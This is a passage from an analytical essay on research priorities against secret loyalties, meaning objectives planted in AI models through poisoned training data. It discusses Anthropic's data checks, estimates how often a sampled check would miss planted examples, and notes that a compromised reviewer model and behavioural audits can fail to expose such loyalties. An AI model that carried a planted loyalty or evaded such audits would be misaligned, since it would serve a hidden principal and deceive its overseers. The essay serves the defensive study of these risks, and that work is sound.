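Only four people rated the detection of poisoned data. If one of them had scored its tractability two points higher, the average would have risen from 3.0 to 3.5. Respondents also finished in March 2025, before the coups report and the experiment with 250 poisoned documents. O'Brien and colleagues treat the results as only a rough guide.

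The survey still fits the evidence on security fairly well. Recording every piece of training data and approving every change is a big engineering project, and $10 million would pay for little of it. Building a small disloyal model and testing whether auditors can catch it is much cheaper, and it resembles the evaluation work that respondents rated highly. So the survey is a reason to doubt that small grants can secure the supply chain, but not that they can pay for useful experiments.

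### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic publishes safety goals with target dates and reports on whether it has met them. In February 2026 it set a goal of systematically checking its training data by 1 October. Claude would review a representative sample of the data and scores used in post-training for egregious conflicts with Claude's Constitution, the public document that sets out the character and principles Anthropic wants the model to have. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that the company was moderately confident of achieving this.

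Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. A recent repeat on another sample also flagged nothing. Anthropic plans to keep the public Constitution up to date while it reconsiders which goals would do most for alignment.

That is a sensible reason to drop a check meant to catch training data that openly contradicts the Constitution. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has planted anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one post-training example in 10,000 is planted, that the sample contains 10,000 examples, and that Claude recognises 40% of the planted ones. The chance that it flags none of them is

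(1 − 0.0001 × 0.40)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 67%

The check would therefore miss the attack about two times in three. It didn't cover pretraining data, and data that looks harmless would get past it however large the sample. Claude would also be a poor reviewer if the attacker had already made it loyal to him. Anthropic could learn more from a check that finds nothing else by secretly adding some known bad examples and counting how many Claude finds.

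Anthropic's remaining goals are better aimed at tampering. By January 2027 it wants an "eyes on everything" state, with central records of all its critical AI development and AI systems that search those records for suspicious behaviour. The goal explicitly covers manipulation of training by insiders, outside attackers or AI models. By July 2027 Anthropic wants to have completed a strong majority of a list of security improvements meant to protect its model weights and training.

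Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. This could reveal whether somebody has replaced an audited model with a disloyal one. While building it, Anthropic began attaching digital signatures to all the text its models process internally, and the signatures have exposed one rare, harmless fault.

These goals partly address the concern of Banerjee, who wasn't confident in May that companies were doing enough monitoring and logging. But Anthropic warns that it may change the goals, and it has redacted parts of the roadmap, so outsiders can't fully judge it. The records would also do little to restrain an executive who could decide what the system recorded or who saw its alerts. One company's plans are also weak evidence about the others, and any of them might supply an army or a bank.

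### Starting now or waiting for better AI

In his January 2026 note for Forethought, Davidson accepts that data poisoning could be catastrophic only with AI much more capable than the models of the time. But he gives three reasons to start early, ranked by importance.

The most important task is to develop defensive techniques before anyone needs them. One proposal is to hold contests in which one team plants an objective in a test model and another tries to find it. The defenders start with the best current methods and keep them fixed while the attackers improve. Once the attackers win, the defenders can change their methods. If they still can't find the objective, the organisers give them extra advantages, such as secrecy about their methods, until they win reliably. The contest then shows which precautions a company would need.

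His next reason is to forecast when catastrophic attacks will become possible. Davidson guessed in January that audits relying only on a model's behaviour could probably catch a secret loyalty. In May, Lamerton and Roger found that such audits never exposed the narrow loyalty they had planted unless the auditor knew the politician's name. Davidson may have meant a broader loyalty, but the result shows that a cheap experiment can quickly correct an expert's guess.

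The last reason is to choose security measures, such as complete records of training data, early enough for companies to build them.

A reasonable person could still prefer to wait. TrojAI spent years developing methods for small models, and its own researchers then judged the traditional methods obsolete for large language models. AI may also soon do such research far more cheaply. Anthropic compared an automated system for breaking its safeguards against biological weapons with the human participants in its bug bounties, which pay people to find weaknesses. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

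Suppose that a dollar will buy five times as much defensive research once such systems can do most of it, and that half of today's results will be useless by then. If a dollar's worth of research today counts as 1, a dollar spent now leaves 0.5 and a saved dollar buys 5, so saving is ten times better if the field does no more work then than it does now. But if everyone else waits too and the field then does 20 times as much work, each added piece of work is worth about a twentieth as much, on the same assumption of diminishing returns that puts E in the formula for marginal priority. The saved dollar is then worth only 5 / 20 = 0.25, half as much as a dollar spent now.

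A more serious problem with waiting is that AI able to do the defensive research may also be able to pass a loyalty on to its successors. Defenders might have useful help only briefly before the danger begins, and they couldn't be sure that the help was loyal to them. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. The wait for that help may be months rather than years, so defenders would lose little during the wait but have hardly any time afterwards to do the research.

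The case for waiting is strongest against Davidson's most important reason for starting now, the need to develop techniques, because AI could speed up that work more than almost any other. It is weak against the other two reasons, forecasting and record-keeping. A forecast loses its value if it arrives after the event, and companies can't go back and create records for data they have already used. A researcher willing to wait might therefore leave the fine details of detection methods until later and work now on measuring how hard broad loyalties are to plant.

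### How Davidson would divide the effort

Davidson would give about 55% of additional machine-learning research to Plan B, in which companies audit their models and stop anyone from swapping them but don't record all their training data. He would give about 40% to Plan A, which adds those records, and about 5% to Plan C, which has only the audits.

Plan C is the most dangerous, but it gets little research because it needs ordinary security work instead. Research on Plan A would improve the filters and audits that companies would use for years, but defenders start with a strong advantage there, so the remaining risk is lower.

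Plan B leaves more risk to reduce than Plan A does. It also matters most if superhuman AI arrives soon, so research on it is urgent, while work on Plan A might be able to wait. Because Davidson expects Plan B to be inadequate eventually, he would devote more of that research to forecasting and demonstrating the risk than to perfecting techniques.

Davidson offers these percentages tentatively, and events since January are a reason to move them further towards Plan B. Over the following months, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose from less than 1% to about a quarter. If that pace continues, the danger is more likely to arrive before companies have finished their records. Plan A makes more sense for someone who expects AI progress to slow down.

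### A worked estimate

The formula for marginal priority can compare research on planted objectives with research on accidental misalignment. The inputs below are assumptions for illustration:

| Input | Planted objectives | Accidental misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe (p) | 1% | 10% |
| Harm if it happens (H) | 1 | 1 |
| Share removed by doubling the effort (s) | 1/10 | 1/20 |
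| People already at work (E) | 20 | 600 |

One more person working on planted objectives removes

0.01 × 1 × 0.10 / 20 = 0.00005

units of expected harm. One more person working on accidental misalignment removes

0.10 × 1 × 0.05 / 600 ≈ 0.0000083

Although the danger is a tenth as likely, the first is six times the second, mostly because the field is 30 times smaller.

A sixfold advantage sounds comfortable, but it isn't. Each row of the next table changes only the inputs named in it.

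| Change to the inputs | Value per added person, compared with accidental misalignment |
|---|---|
| None | 6 times |
| Planted objectives have a 3% risk | 18 times |
| Human takeover is half as bad as AI takeover | 3 times |
| Human takeover is a tenth as bad | 0.6 times |
| Ordinary security removes 60% of the risk anyway | 2.4 times |
| Ordinary security removes 90% of the risk anyway | 0.6 times |
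| 200 people already do relevant work | 0.6 times |
| Human takeover is half as bad and security removes 70% | 0.9 times |

Planted objectives lose their advantage if human takeover is less than a sixth as bad as AI takeover, if security removes more than about 83% of the risk, or if more than 120 people already do work that counts. Milder doubts about two inputs are also enough to reverse the order when combined, as in the last row.

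Counting 200 people is defensible, given how many study backdoors and audits. But a critic who includes them has to use a value of s that fits the larger count, because doubling it means adding 200 people rather than 20. If that removed three-tenths of the risk instead of one-tenth, planted objectives would still come out 1.8 times better.

The advantage also shrinks as people join. If each further doubling still removes a tenth of the risk, the advantage disappears once the specialist field reaches 120 people. Even someone who accepts every favourable input should therefore want about 100 more people on planted objectives, not several hundred.

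### What this means for those who decide

AI developers need this estimate less than anyone else because they can remove much of the risk themselves. They should make sure that customers get the model they audited, record their training data, and test their reviews with planted examples. Deciding who receives the alerts is harder. If alerts went only to the chief executive, nobody else would be warned about the chief executive, who is the insider with the most power to cause harm. Anthropic already shares its unredacted roadmap with its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, so alerts about senior staff could go to them too.

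A funder with $5 million could pay 20 researchers for a year at $250,000 each, which would nominally double the size of the field. Supervision is harder to buy. The MATS stream offers one or two hours of individual meetings a week, and a field with a handful of experienced people can't absorb 20 beginners quickly. A cautious funder might first pay for the inexpensive test of existing backdoor defences on loyal models, because the result would show how large E is. If the old defences worked well, the case for a separate field would be much weaker. Supply-chain security suits a richer funder, since O'Brien and colleagues recommend programmes of more than $10 million over two to five years.

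Governments can afford that, and they are also large buyers of AI. Banerjee and Aarne want the United States to recruit three programme managers to run new research programmes on detecting tampered models, securing AI infrastructure, and controlling AI systems in use. The first programme would work on detecting tampering in large language models, a problem TrojAI left unsolved. They also recommend voluntary security standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and a centre where AI companies and security agencies can share information about threats. Kwon and colleagues add that governments should buy AI from several companies and get their testing tools from a source other than the companies being tested. These measures would not restrain a president if the testers answered only to him, so a legislature would need its own access to the test results.

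For an individual researcher, their own skills matter more than the averages. Someone who is ten times as productive in their present work on accidental misalignment as they would be on loyalties shouldn't switch for a sixfold advantage. A researcher who is unsure how bad human takeover would be can work on audits that look for both kinds of hidden goal, since that work keeps most of its value either way. Researchers can also try the work before committing to it, as Lamerton did with his six-week pilot.
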